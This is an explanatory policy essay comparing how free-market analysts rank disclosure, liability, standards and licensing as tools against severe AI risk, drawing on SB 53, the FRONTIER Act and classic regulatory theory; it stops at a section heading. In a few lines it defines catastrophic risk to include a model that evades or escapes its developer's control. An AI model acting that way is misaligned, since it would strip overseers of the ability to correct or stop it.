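# How free-market analysts rank disclosure, liability, standards and licensing for AI

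## The four instruments and the analysts who compare them

In the United States, proposals to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI) draw mainly on four legal instruments: disclosure, liability, standards and licensing. Severe risks here are of the kind covered by the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill covers incidents in which an AI model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The routes to such harm include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. Most proposals place their heavier duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each proposal sets its own threshold.

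Free-market analysts, meaning writers and think-tank scholars who oppose new regulation by default and expect its proponents to justify it, tend to rank the four instruments by how much each restricts developers. They usually consider disclosure one of the least restrictive and licensing one of the most. Many would prefer that government add little or nothing to existing law, but the ranking matters if government does act on severe AI risk and has to choose which instrument to try first.

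### One release under four rules

An AI model that writes excellent software may also be able to find security holes in other people's software, which a criminal gang could use to break into a hospital network. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public after internal tests showed that it could find and exploit vulnerabilities throughout the digital economy. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, recounts in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that Anthropic instead gave a small group of companies access so that they could strengthen their defences.

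A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish information or report it to the government, but not to obtain approval. Liability makes the developer answer for harm after it occurs, usually by paying damages. A standard sets a requirement for conduct or results, and may be voluntary or legally binding. Licensing forbids the developer from releasing an AI system until the government permits it.

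| Instrument | Before release | At release | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish how it tests for hacking ability and how it will respond to the results | Publish a report on the model's abilities and risks, with no need to wait for an answer | Report the incident to government |
| Liability | No set duty, though the prospect of a lawsuit is a reason for care | None | Pay damages if a court holds it responsible |
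| Standards | Test and protect the model in the stated way | Meet the stated requirement, perhaps with an outside auditor's confirmation | Face a penalty if the standard was binding and the developer broke it |
| Licensing | Submit the model or its test results to government | Wait for permission | Risk losing the permission |

Dean Ball, now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, drafted a federal bill that shows how much a disclosure rule can require, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Its main provision would require developers that spent $1 billion or more on AI research and development in the preceding 36 months to publish a safety framework describing which abilities they regard as dangerous, how they test for them, and what would make them stop training or releasing a model. Ball's list of dangerous abilities includes helping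 with a cyberattack on critical systems, so the developer in the example would have to state publicly how much hacking ability would lead it to hold a model back. It would choose that level itself, without needing an official's approval. It could also redact sensitive details if it explained why and kept the full text for five years.

Liability takes two forms. Existing-law liability arises under general law that wasn't written for AI, such as negligence, product liability or fraud. New statutory liability comes from a statute aimed at AI that creates or enlarges responsibility. The libertarian Cato Institute stresses that existing law contains no AI exception, and Ball's draft relies on existing law too. The draft would ask courts to consider how the developer distributed the model and who had "material control" when the harm occurred. If the gang used the developer's own online service,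 the developer may have been able to cut it off. If the gang downloaded a copy and ran it on its own machines, the developer probably could not. The draft attaches no presumption to either fact and gives victims no new right to sue.

Standards range from general guidance to precise tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that many free-market analysts like for its flexibility. AEI's John Bailey offers a more exact version in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026). He reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have proposed scoring the risks of models much as security specialists score software flaws, and he would tie each level of severity to an action set in advance. The developer in the example could then look up what its test results required. But a score is only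 as reliable as the testing behind it, so proposals for standards often include verification, a check by someone outside the developer that its statements are true or that it meets the standard.

Under licensing in the strict sense, a developer cannot release a model until officials approve it. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes such a system, with mandatory vetting of the most powerful models and a ban on releasing any that fail. The FRONTIER Act would also let government block a release, but under this provision the developer may go ahead unless officials act. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order at a hearing. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

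### Rules that act before harm and after it

Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it imposes duties before any harm occurs, and *ex post* if it responds to harm after the fact. Licensing is the clearest ex ante instrument, and a damages suit is the clearest ex post one. Adam Thierer, a resident senior fellow at the R Street Institute, based much of his testimony for the House hearing "AI at a Crossroads" (2025) on this distinction. He contrasted a European habit of regulating first with an American habit of trying first, and he objected to audits and impact assessments that states impose on developers in advance. He said states could continue to police harmful uses ex post through laws that apply to everyone.

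A preference for rules that apply after harm occurs does not by itself explain the free-market ranking. If only timing mattered, liability would be the lightest of the four instruments and disclosure would belong with licensing, because disclosure duties begin before any harm. Yet free-market analysts rank disclosure among the lightest. Liability also affects behavior before harm occurs, since a developer that expects to pay for a cyberattack has a reason to test its model now. Lyons relies on this effect. He argues that companies already have commercial reasons to police themselves, and that lawsuits over real injuries reinforce those reasons and show which design choices cause harm. Industry standards can then grow out of the cases.

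That process relies on lessons from past injuries, which is tolerable for faulty chatbots but much less so for an attack on a power grid. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls ex post liability alone inadequate for frontier AI and "in certain respects perverse". He connects this worry with society's reliance on developers to discover the risks, and he wants government or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate.

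The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes the fullest free-market case for waiting, in comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It bases its argument on the economic idea of option value. Rules written early, on poor information, are hard to undo, and a regulator that waits can write better ones once it has seen what goes wrong. In the meantime, agencies enforce the general law on fraud, discrimination and product safety. ICLE calls this "strategic forbearance" and cites the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a precedent. The act barred the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to tell participants about the risks in writing and disclose their vehicles' safety records, and injured people could still sue them for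 damages under tort law.

The precedent is more mixed than ICLE suggests. By ICLE's account, the aviation agency kept its authority to license launches and enforce safety standards that protect the general public. Congress held back from regulating the risks to people who had read the warnings and chosen to fly. A hospital patient whose records are lost in an AI-assisted cyberattack made no such choice, so they are more like a bystander under the flight path than a passenger.

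### Where the analysts differ

The analysts share a suspicion of prior approval. They part company over how much new law they would accept short of it.

Kristian Stout, ICLE's director of innovation policy, is among the more reluctant. When the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation in March 2026, he welcomed its "focus on harms rather than speculative risks" and its reliance on existing legal institutions (ICLE, 2026). Ball's institution, the Foundation for American Innovation, also welcomed the framework, but in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* it objected that the framework contained no transparency or safety-testing requirements for frontier companies and no protection for whistleblowers. The two organisations therefore disagreed about whether the absence of a disclosure rule was a gap.

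Ball served as a senior policy adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as Lawfare notes. In his 2025 draft, he prefers tort law to licensing and adds disclosure for the largest developers. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who finds ex post liability inadequate, argued that regulation should apply to large developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses. Ball went further than his draft in a *New York Times* article with Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI. There he asked Congress to "mandate audits of A.I. developers' safety claims and processes", whereas the draft only required developers to explain whether and when they would use outside checkers. The quotation appears in Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile newsletter piece that describes the idea as favoring big companies.

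Thierer often writes with Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), the two argued against approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, and said that government could instead support voluntary testing, standards and information-sharing. Thierer's position on disclosure is less clear. In September 2025 he testified to Congress that "light-touch" federal rules could include transparency requirements or tailored liability rules, and asked it to override many state AI laws. Three months later he warned Bloomberg Government (2025) that disclosure mandates can backfire by producing information of little use, and suggested that reporting focus on critical incidents. He seems willing to accept a narrow federal disclosure rule, but perhaps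 not much more.

AEI has no house position. Lyons would rely on company incentives and the courts. Will Rinehart, a senior fellow there who studies the political economy of technology, doubts that the model is the right thing to regulate. For chemical and biological weapons, he argues in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), the real danger is access to the materials. Rinehart also asked several AI models how long a developer would need to comply with an early version of New York's bill, and got estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. That is about half to one and a half working years for one employee, at companies whose models cost $100 million or more to train. These rough figures hardly suggest a crushing burden. His stronger objection is that the bill combined transparency, audits and liability in a single scheme. Bailey, also at AEI, wants a national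 standard for independent audits and regular government access to models before release, but no government control over the release itself.

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at Cato, opposes prior approval as firmly as anyone here. In June 2026, the federal government's use of export controls, which are rules on supplying technology to foreigners, made Anthropic withdraw two models. Londoño responded with *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an "FDA For AI"* (2026), in which he nevertheless urged Congress to write a statute with clear limits. He argued that a formal approval agency would at least have to give reasons and hear appeals. Chilson and Thierer had reached a similar view days after the withdrawal, in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026). Londoño calls the new arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". The general term is de facto licensing, which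 means that no law requires permission but a developer cannot in practice proceed without it.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, publishes legal and policy advice that overlaps with these analysts' work. Thierer's testimony cites one of its articles, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, on the constitutional limits of state AI laws. But a16z belongs in a separate category because it invests in AI companies and stands to gain or lose money from the rules it discusses. Its claims about what regulation costs start-ups therefore need support from someone without that stake.

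Some people outside the free-market camp partly share this ranking. Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that government should build the capacity to regulate competently later, rather than restrict AI early or take a hands-off approach. His list of first steps begins with reporting requirements, transparency mandates and whistleblower protections. He values these measures as preparation for possible regulation, and some free-market analysts are wary of them for that reason.

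### The choice in December 2026

Three states now have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act centre on published safety frameworks, and Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The FRONTIER Act, which was introduced and referred to House committees, would replace the overlapping parts of all three laws with federal disclosure, audits and an emergency power to suspend a model. Other federal proposals differ mainly over who decides whether a model is released. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require evaluation before release but would not let government block the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same month that releases that don't meet high safety standards should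 be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

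## What makes one rule more restrictive than another

Economists and lawyers ranked regulatory instruments from light to heavy long before anyone proposed to license an AI model, in areas such as barber licensing, airline fares and the cancer risk of food additives. Their lists resemble the free-market ranking of AI rules but don't quite match it, partly because each author measured something slightly different.

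### Control over who may work

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) set out three levels of government control over an occupation. Under registration, everyone in the trade must sign an official list, but officials cannot refuse anyone willing to sign. Under certification, the government vouches for a person's skill but lets uncertified rivals work. For example, anyone may keep accounts for a living, but only someone who has passed a test may call themselves a certified public accountant. Under licensing, anyone who practises without a licence faces a fine or jail.

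Friedman seems to have ranked these measures partly by how strong a justification government has for them, not only by how strictly they bind. Registration is compulsory for everyone in a trade, whereas an accountant can work without certification. Friedman still placed certification second and thought it much harder to justify than registration, because private bodies can usually do the certifying themselves.

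Friedman saw no ground for government to interfere when a patient chooses a bad doctor and harms only himself. But he acknowledged the best argument for licensing, which is that an incompetent doctor might start an epidemic among people who never chose him. He still opposed licensing, even for doctors, and replied to most of its supporters that a certificate gives buyers all the information they need. A certificate doesn't protect the neighbours who catch the disease, however. The severe risks in the AI debate mostly fall on third parties in the same way, so his case against licensing is weaker for AI than for barbers.

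The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that fights licensing in court, later produced a much longer list. *The Inverted Pyramid* (Ross 2017) starts with four voluntary arrangements: market competition, sellers' disclosure of their own records, private certification, and voluntary bonding or insurance. (A bond is a third company's promise to compensate the customer if the work goes wrong.) Seven government measures follow, starting with the least restrictive: private lawsuits, laws against deceptive trade practices, inspections, compulsory bonding or insurance, registration, state certification and licensing. Ross asks legislators to demand evidence of harm and then choose the least restrictive measure that would address it. The firm's earlier, shorter *Occupations* also offered a menu of options "from least to most intrusive". The idea had some bipartisan appeal. The Cato Institute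 noted that an Obama White House report also recommended a menu of options less burdensome than licensing.

The pyramid includes disclosure only as something sellers do voluntarily. Its closest equivalent to compulsory reporting is registration, which Ross ranks ninth of eleven, as more restrictive than lawsuits and inspections, although he considers it simple and inexpensive compared with licensing. This is probably because people must register before starting work, while inspectors usually come later. Inspections can also hold up work, however, since Ross mentions building inspectors who must approve a project before it can be finished. If his order were applied to AI, a duty to file reports with a government office could count as more restrictive than liability.

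### Control over what a firm makes

Lists covering products and hazards put information rules much nearer the light end. In his 1994 book *Regulation: Legal Form and Economic Theory*, the British legal scholar Anthony Ogus arranged instruments by the degree of state intervention. Information rules were among the lightest, prior approval was the heaviest, and standards came between them. He also divided standards into three types. A target standard penalises a firm for causing a stated harm but lets the firm choose how to avoid it. A performance standard says what the product must achieve. A specification standard dictates the materials or method. For an AI model that can write attack software, a target standard might penalise the developer if the model contributed to a computer break-in, a performance standard might require the model to refuse a set share of test requests, and a specification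 standard might prescribe a particular filter.

The US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations for the president, gives agencies similar advice in Circular A-4, its guide to analysing rules. In the 2003 version, the office generally prefers informational measures where the problem is a lack of information, because a label or rating leaves buyers more choice than a compulsory standard or a ban. It also prefers performance standards to design standards. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, would turn this kind of preference into a required sequence. Agencies would have to consider market-oriented options first, which by the center's definition include information requirements and performance standards, and justify any move to command-and-control regulation.

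The circular puts disclosure first because the problem it addresses is ignorance, and its advice doesn't carry over to every other problem. An essay in the magazine *Regulation* (1980) made a similar distinction. It suggested that better public information about hazardous products might serve consumers more sensibly than federal standards. For air and water pollution it suggested taxes, presumably because information does little to protect people from pollution they are already exposed to.

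Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, built a theory of regulation on matching the tool to the problem. Breyer (1979), in *Analizando el fracaso en la regulación*, the Spanish edition of a *Harvard Law Review* article, takes the unregulated market as the norm and asks anyone who wants intervention to show that it serves a public purpose the market cannot. He defends this presumption as a useful method for finding regulatory failures that people with quite different politics could accept, and does not base it on individual liberty.

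His example of workplace safety shows how the method works. Someone may favour safety rules because workers don't know the risks, because accidents hurt people outside the firm, or because workers are too poor to bargain for protection. Government can address workers' ignorance by supplying information, but that will not fix the harm to outsiders. Breyer's 1982 book, *Regulation and Its Reform*, lists the alternatives to traditional regulation as antitrust law, disclosure, taxes, marketable property rights, changes in liability rules, bargaining and nationalisation. These alternatives suit different problems and are not listed as a ranking.

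The theory is also least developed for uncertain risks to life and limb, where frontier AI proposals are concentrated. Vaupel (1983), reviewing the book, objected that it was essentially about prices and markets and barely covered the difficulties of regulating such risks.

### Thierer's continuum

In a 2013 law review article on "technopanics" and again in his book *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer ranked the ways a society can respond to a new technology from least to most restrictive. The first is adaptation, in which people learn to live with a risk through trial and error and changing social norms. The second is resilience, which covers education, transparency, labelling and tools that help people protect themselves. The third is anticipatory regulation, which imposes safeguards in advance, such as licensing or restrictive default settings. The last is prohibition.

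This continuum rests on permissionless innovation, the presumption that people should be free to try new technologies by default. Under this presumption, anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that the technology will do serious harm, and society can deal with lesser problems as they appear. Thierer applied the idea to AI in testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024. He asked Congress to let AI entrepreneurs go ahead by default, to regulate what AI systems do rather than how developers build them, and to avoid treating new services as "guilty until proven innocent".

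Transparency falls on the less restrictive side of this continuum, which roughly matches the place of disclosure in the free-market ranking. Labels and public education help users cope with a risk that already exists. But a statute that fines developers who don't publish a safety framework before release also imposes a safeguard in advance. Such a statute could reasonably be classed as either resilience or anticipatory regulation, and Thierer's wavering over disclosure mandates may reflect that ambiguity.

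### Who borrowed from whom

The evidence supports only some of the possible lines of influence from Friedman to the AI debate. His influence on the Institute for Justice is certain. In *Thinkers of Freedom and IJ*, the firm calls his work on occupational licensing "central to our mission from the outset".

Neel Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a Stanford-based team who are not free-market analysts, also apply Breyer's work to AI. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* cites his 1982 book for the point that regulation can fail because government has chosen the wrong tool, and applies this to disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. In their example, restricting large language models to prevent bioweapons may achieve little if the same knowledge is in libraries and the real gaps are in the control of laboratories and materials. They also find that the textbook categories of regulation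 are more malleable in practice than their names imply.

The evidence points to a different source for Thierer, whose testimony cites the Clinton administration's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce as the precursor. That framework left the early internet largely free of prior approval. Thierer does share an analogy with Friedman, since his online list of his AI writings includes a 2023 essay whose title warns of "AI Occupational Licensing". He also used to work at the Mercatus Center. These facts place him in the same intellectual circle, but they don't establish that he took his ordering from any of the older ones.

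### The burdens inside the word

The lists differ because "restrictive" can refer to at least seven burdens: the need for permission, control over method, cost, delay, the burden of proof, official discretion and the difficulty of undoing a decision. The same rule can impose some of these heavily and others lightly.

Friedman's registration and licensing both make a person deal with an office before starting work, but only the licensing office can refuse permission. Rules also differ in how much they control the method of work. Breyer observed that regulators tend to end up with standards that prescribe a design, because inspectors can check a design easily, even though performance standards leave more room for new technology. A detailed technical standard that requires nobody's permission could therefore constrain an engineer more than a licence granted on test results alone.

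Cost and delay are also separate burdens. According to Breyer, a full test of whether one food additive caused cancer cost more than half a million dollars in the 1970s, and that was a burden whether or not anybody had to wait for the result. He also described car safety standards that took the government seven years to develop for brakes and nearly eight for tyres, but manufacturers went on selling cars throughout. Under case-by-case approval, a manufacturer cannot sell a product until the regulator approves it.

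Friedman, Breyer and Thierer all want the burden of proof to fall on whoever proposes a rule. Prior approval places another burden of proof on whoever proposes a product. Breyer found that regulators held new food additives to a stricter test than those already on sale, so a new additive could fail even when it was safer than the one it would replace. Similarly, if only new AI models need approval, a model that resists misuse better than its predecessor could be rejected while the predecessor stays on the market.

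In Breyer's account, officials had the most discretion when they awarded airline routes and television licences. The Civil Aeronautics Board weighed several factors in no fixed order of priority, and its own staff described its choice of airlines as random. The Federal Communications Commission also had discretion over renewals, but had refused to renew a television licence only twice in its history. Its wide discretion therefore posed little threat to established broadcasters but did much to keep others out. Londoño's complaint about the export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026 was also largely about discretion.

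Some rules are hard to undo even after they have clearly failed. The federal road safety agency discovered in 1976 that its 1969 standard for protecting passengers' heads did not work, and it had still not managed to change it when Breyer wrote. Licensing laws may be even harder to undo, since Ross reports that legislatures almost never repeal them without a court order.

The table applies the seven burdens to simple versions of three AI rules.

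| Burden | Publish a report | Pay damages after harm | Obtain approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | None | None | Required |
| Control over method | Little | Indirect, through what courts regard as reasonable care | Depends on the test for approval |
| Cost | Modest and fairly predictable | Usually nothing, occasionally enormous | The application, plus sales lost during the wait |
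| Delay | None if the report can accompany the release | None | Lasts until officials decide |
| Burden of proof | The developer must inform but need not persuade | The injured person must persuade a court | The developer must persuade officials |
| Discretion | Small if the law lists the contents | Judges and juries decide what care was due | Large if the criteria are vague |
| Difficulty of undoing | The developer cannot take back a published secret | An appeal can overturn a judgment | A later approval does not restore lost time |

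If one rule is at least as heavy as another in every row, and heavier in at least one, it is more restrictive however the burdens are weighted. This test gives only a partial order, which ranks some pairs of rules and leaves others open. The ranking is surest when one rule contains the other. A licence that requires the developer to publish a report and then wait for an answer is heavier than a rule that requires only the report. Most licensing proposals include disclosure and add to it, which is why the two ends of the free-market ranking hold up fairly well.

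The middle of the ranking is much less secure. Liability doesn't require developers to get permission or delay a release, so by those measures it is no more restrictive than disclosure. But a developer can estimate the cost of a report in advance, while a court judgment after a catastrophe could bankrupt it. Which is more restrictive depends on whether one worries more about a small, certain burden or a large, uncertain one. Economists who compare liability with regulation, such as Steven Shavell, mostly ask instead which of the two would prevent more harm for the money.

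Disclosure is usually less restrictive than approval, but unusual details can reverse that order. Suppose officials must approve, within 48 hours, any model that passes a published test, while a separate rule requires developers to disclose "all material risks", with heavy fines and no definition of "material". The approval rule requires permission and causes slightly more delay, but the disclosure rule leaves more to officials' discretion and perhaps costs more to comply with, so a developer could sensibly prefer the approval rule.

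### What a month is worth

Cost is the easiest of these burdens to quantify, and a hypothetical example shows how much delay can matter. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day. A public report costs $2 million and an outside audit costs $5 million, and neither delays the release. Approval has no fee but takes 30 days, which defers $300 million of revenue, or 150 times the cost of the report and 60 times the cost of the audit. On these figures, the free-market ranking is correct by a wide margin.

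Deferred revenue can sometimes be recovered, however. If every customer bought a month later, the developer would lose only the interest on $300 million, or about $2.5 million at 10 percent a year. That is close to the cost of the report and half the cost of the audit. The developer would lose most of the $300 million, less whatever it saves by not running the model, if customers pay by subscription or sign up with a rival during the wait, or if a newer model will replace this one on a fixed date. Treating the full $300 million as the cost of licensing assumes the worst case, though the true loss is probably closer to that figure than to $2.5 million because frontier models go out of date quickly.

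An audit becomes more restrictive if the developer must complete it before release. Each day of waiting then costs up to $10 million, so a half-day delay could double the $5 million audit bill. A rule that is legally a standard may then impose much the same economic burden as a licence. The auditor's deadline could matter more to a developer than the auditor's fee.

Which rule is more restrictive also depends on the firm's size. A small developer that earns $50,000 a day gives up at most $1.5 million in a 30-day wait, which is less than the $2 million report. At these costs, approval is cheaper than disclosure for any firm that earns less than about $67,000 a day. This is part of the appeal of spending thresholds like the one in Ball's draft, since a reporting requirement that is trivial for a frontier developer could be the heaviest rule a start-up faces.

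The order can also reverse for the large developer if the rules change. Suppose fifty states each require a report, with definitions and test methods so different that the developer cannot reuse any of its work. At $2 million each, the fifty reports cost $100 million. Now suppose the developer needs only a single federal registration instead. Completing the online form costs $10,000, officials have no power to reject it, and the developer releases the model the same day. The registration is stricter in legal form, because releasing the model without it would be an offence, and Ross counts registration among the more restrictive measures. Yet the state reports cost 10,000 times as much, even though the developer needs nobody's permission to release the model under them.

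If the fifty state laws conflict outright, two disclosure rules could together come close to a ban, which would be worse for a developer than the expense of complying. One state might require the developer to publish the details of a hacking test that another state orders it to keep secret. The developer could not obey both, so it would have to stay out of one state or break the law there.

Such fears explain why some free-market analysts who tolerate one disclosure law worry about having many. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) counted more than 900 AI-related bills in the United States in the first three months of 2025, against 743 in all of 2024. He pointed out that the bills defined terms such as "developer" and "deployer" differently, and often differed on what counts as AI. He proposed a temporary moratorium on new AI rules, with existing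 law still applying, if Congress could not agree on how to override state AI laws.

Those counts are of bills rather than laws, on subjects ranging from discrimination to deepfakes. By December 2026 only three states had laws on frontier AI. Three reports that shared most of their contents might cost the hypothetical developer $3 million or $4 million altogether, less than it earns in half a day.

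## Why disclosure is placed near the bottom

Free-market analysts who accept a disclosure rule for frontier AI rely on four premises. A developer that only has to publish or report information doesn't need permission to release a model. It can also choose its own safety methods. Large developers spend little on compliance, because most of them already write the kind of document the law would require. And lawmakers get evidence about the risks before they commit to stricter rules.

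Whether these premises hold depends on the details of the law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a good test because Ball based part of his federal bill on it, and New York and Illinois later passed similar laws. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down (Lawfare). He then asked a group of experts for a policy framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), proposed an approach known as "trust but verify". Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what the developers claim.

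### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers.

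| What the developer must disclose | Who must do it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | At all times, with a review every year | The public |
| Basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | By the day of release | The public |
| Summary of tests for catastrophic risk | Large developers | By the day of release | The public |
| Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
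| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same office, or for imminent danger a suitable authority such as the police |

The safety framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it guards against theft of unreleased model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine a model's output). The basic facts are much simpler: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer can put all the release information in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

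The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. An attack in which a criminal gang directs a model step by step through a hospital's network might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it does, because humans oversaw it. Ball's list of dangerous abilities is broader on this point.

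A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As under Ball's draft, it must explain its redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

Only the state Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before they passed the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. A developer that earns $10 million a day makes $1 million in under two and a half hours, although fines for several violations could add up. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that never published its basic facts would break the law but face no fine under that clause.

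### Permission, and promises that bind

SB 53 fits the premise about permission almost perfectly, because a developer can publish its report when it releases the model, and no official has to read the report first. If the report is missing or false, the Attorney General can seek a fine but cannot use the act to hold the model back. Most free-market analysts see the absence of any ban on deployment as the law's main attraction, while Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) counts it as a gap.

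But a large developer must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes. Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that can break into a hospital network unaided until certain safeguards are in place. If it then releases such a model without those safeguards, it breaks state law, so the state is enforcing a standard that the developer wrote for itself.

A developer's own framework is a fairly loose constraint, because the developer can rewrite it. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. As written, the rule appears to let a developer drop a condition, release the model the next day and publish its justification three weeks later. When it released the model, it would still have to summarise how it had followed its framework, so a careful reader might notice the change. A developer that cares about its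 reputation may find the embarrassment worse than the fine.

Two other parts of SB 53 go beyond ordinary disclosure. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. They also may not stop employees who work on such risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own superiors, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

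The whistleblower rules govern a developer's treatment of its staff and don't restrict its use of its models. They probably place little burden on an honest developer, and they give the state one of its few ways to learn that a developer isn't doing what its published framework says. But a law that requires publication, compliance and whistleblower protection is more restrictive than one that requires only publication. Analysts who call SB 53 a transparency law are describing its largest part. It still belongs well below licensing in restrictiveness, and a little above the simple reporting rule that the word "disclosure" suggests.

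### Who chooses the safety methods

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics, but lets the developer choose the approach. On outside assessors, for example, a developer could presumably write that it doesn't use any. Stanford Law School notes that the act requires neither independent audits nor red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

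Ball gives the free-market reason for this design in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He accepts that frontier models can already give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, and thinks the risk is large enough to justify "modest policy action". But he expects detailed government rules on how to reduce the risk to cause more problems than they solve. He therefore thinks developers should evaluate and reduce the risks themselves and tell the public how they do it.

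However, the duty to comply with the framework gives developers a reason to say less. It is easy to check whether a company kept a promise to run 1,000 hours of outside testing before each release, but a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. So the more strictly the state enforces published commitments, the vaguer a cautious lawyer will want them to be. California could respond by asking for more detail, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists among the state's choices as it puts the law into practice. Each extra detail required would narrow the developer's freedom a little, since requiring a developer to report which of five tests it ran, for instance, comes close to requiring it to run them.

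Letting developers choose their own methods also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a framework works or whether the developer follows it. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

### Ball's federal bill

Ball published his federal bill in October 2025, a year after he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed transparency rules. He has since moved from the Foundation for American Innovation to OpenAI, according to Ziosi and colleagues, so he now works for a company that his bill would regulate.

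The bill contains two disclosure requirements. The first builds on SB 53 and would require developers above the $1 billion threshold for research spending to publish a safety framework. The second applies to developers of widely used language models, which the bill identifies by monthly active users. These developers would have to publish a model specification that sets out how they intend the model to behave, what instructions they give it, and any constraints or biases they build in. They would also have to explain how they identify children on their service and what they change for them.

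The model specification covers matters that worry families more than bioweapons do. Parents could look up what a developer wants its chatbot to do when a teenager mentions suicide, or whether the developer has given it a political slant. The government would not decide the right answer. When Ball published the bill, he said many companies already wrote such a document but only OpenAI made its own public.

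Ball uses two companies to explain why he wants separate thresholds. Character.AI runs popular companion chatbots, so it would probably have to publish a model specification, but it is unlikely to spend enough on research to need a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence spends large sums on research and plans to sell nothing until it has built an AI far beyond human ability. Ball wants the public to know how that company handles severe risks, but sees no point in making it describe the behaviour of a product that nobody can use.

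In return, for a three-year "learning period", states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or disclosure. Liability under existing law would remain, as would general laws on matters such as civil rights and privacy. States could still regulate how therapists or schools use AI, and choose what their own agencies buy. The two disclosure duties would be permanent, unlike the limit on state laws.

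This trade makes the bill harder to place in the ranking. Ball calls the disclosure duties about as modest a concession as anyone could hope to make in exchange for three years without new state rules. For a large developer that already writes both documents, the package could well remove more burdens than it adds, making it less restrictive than having no federal law. A free-market analyst might therefore support it without thinking that mandatory disclosure has much value of its own.

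### What disclosure costs, and whom

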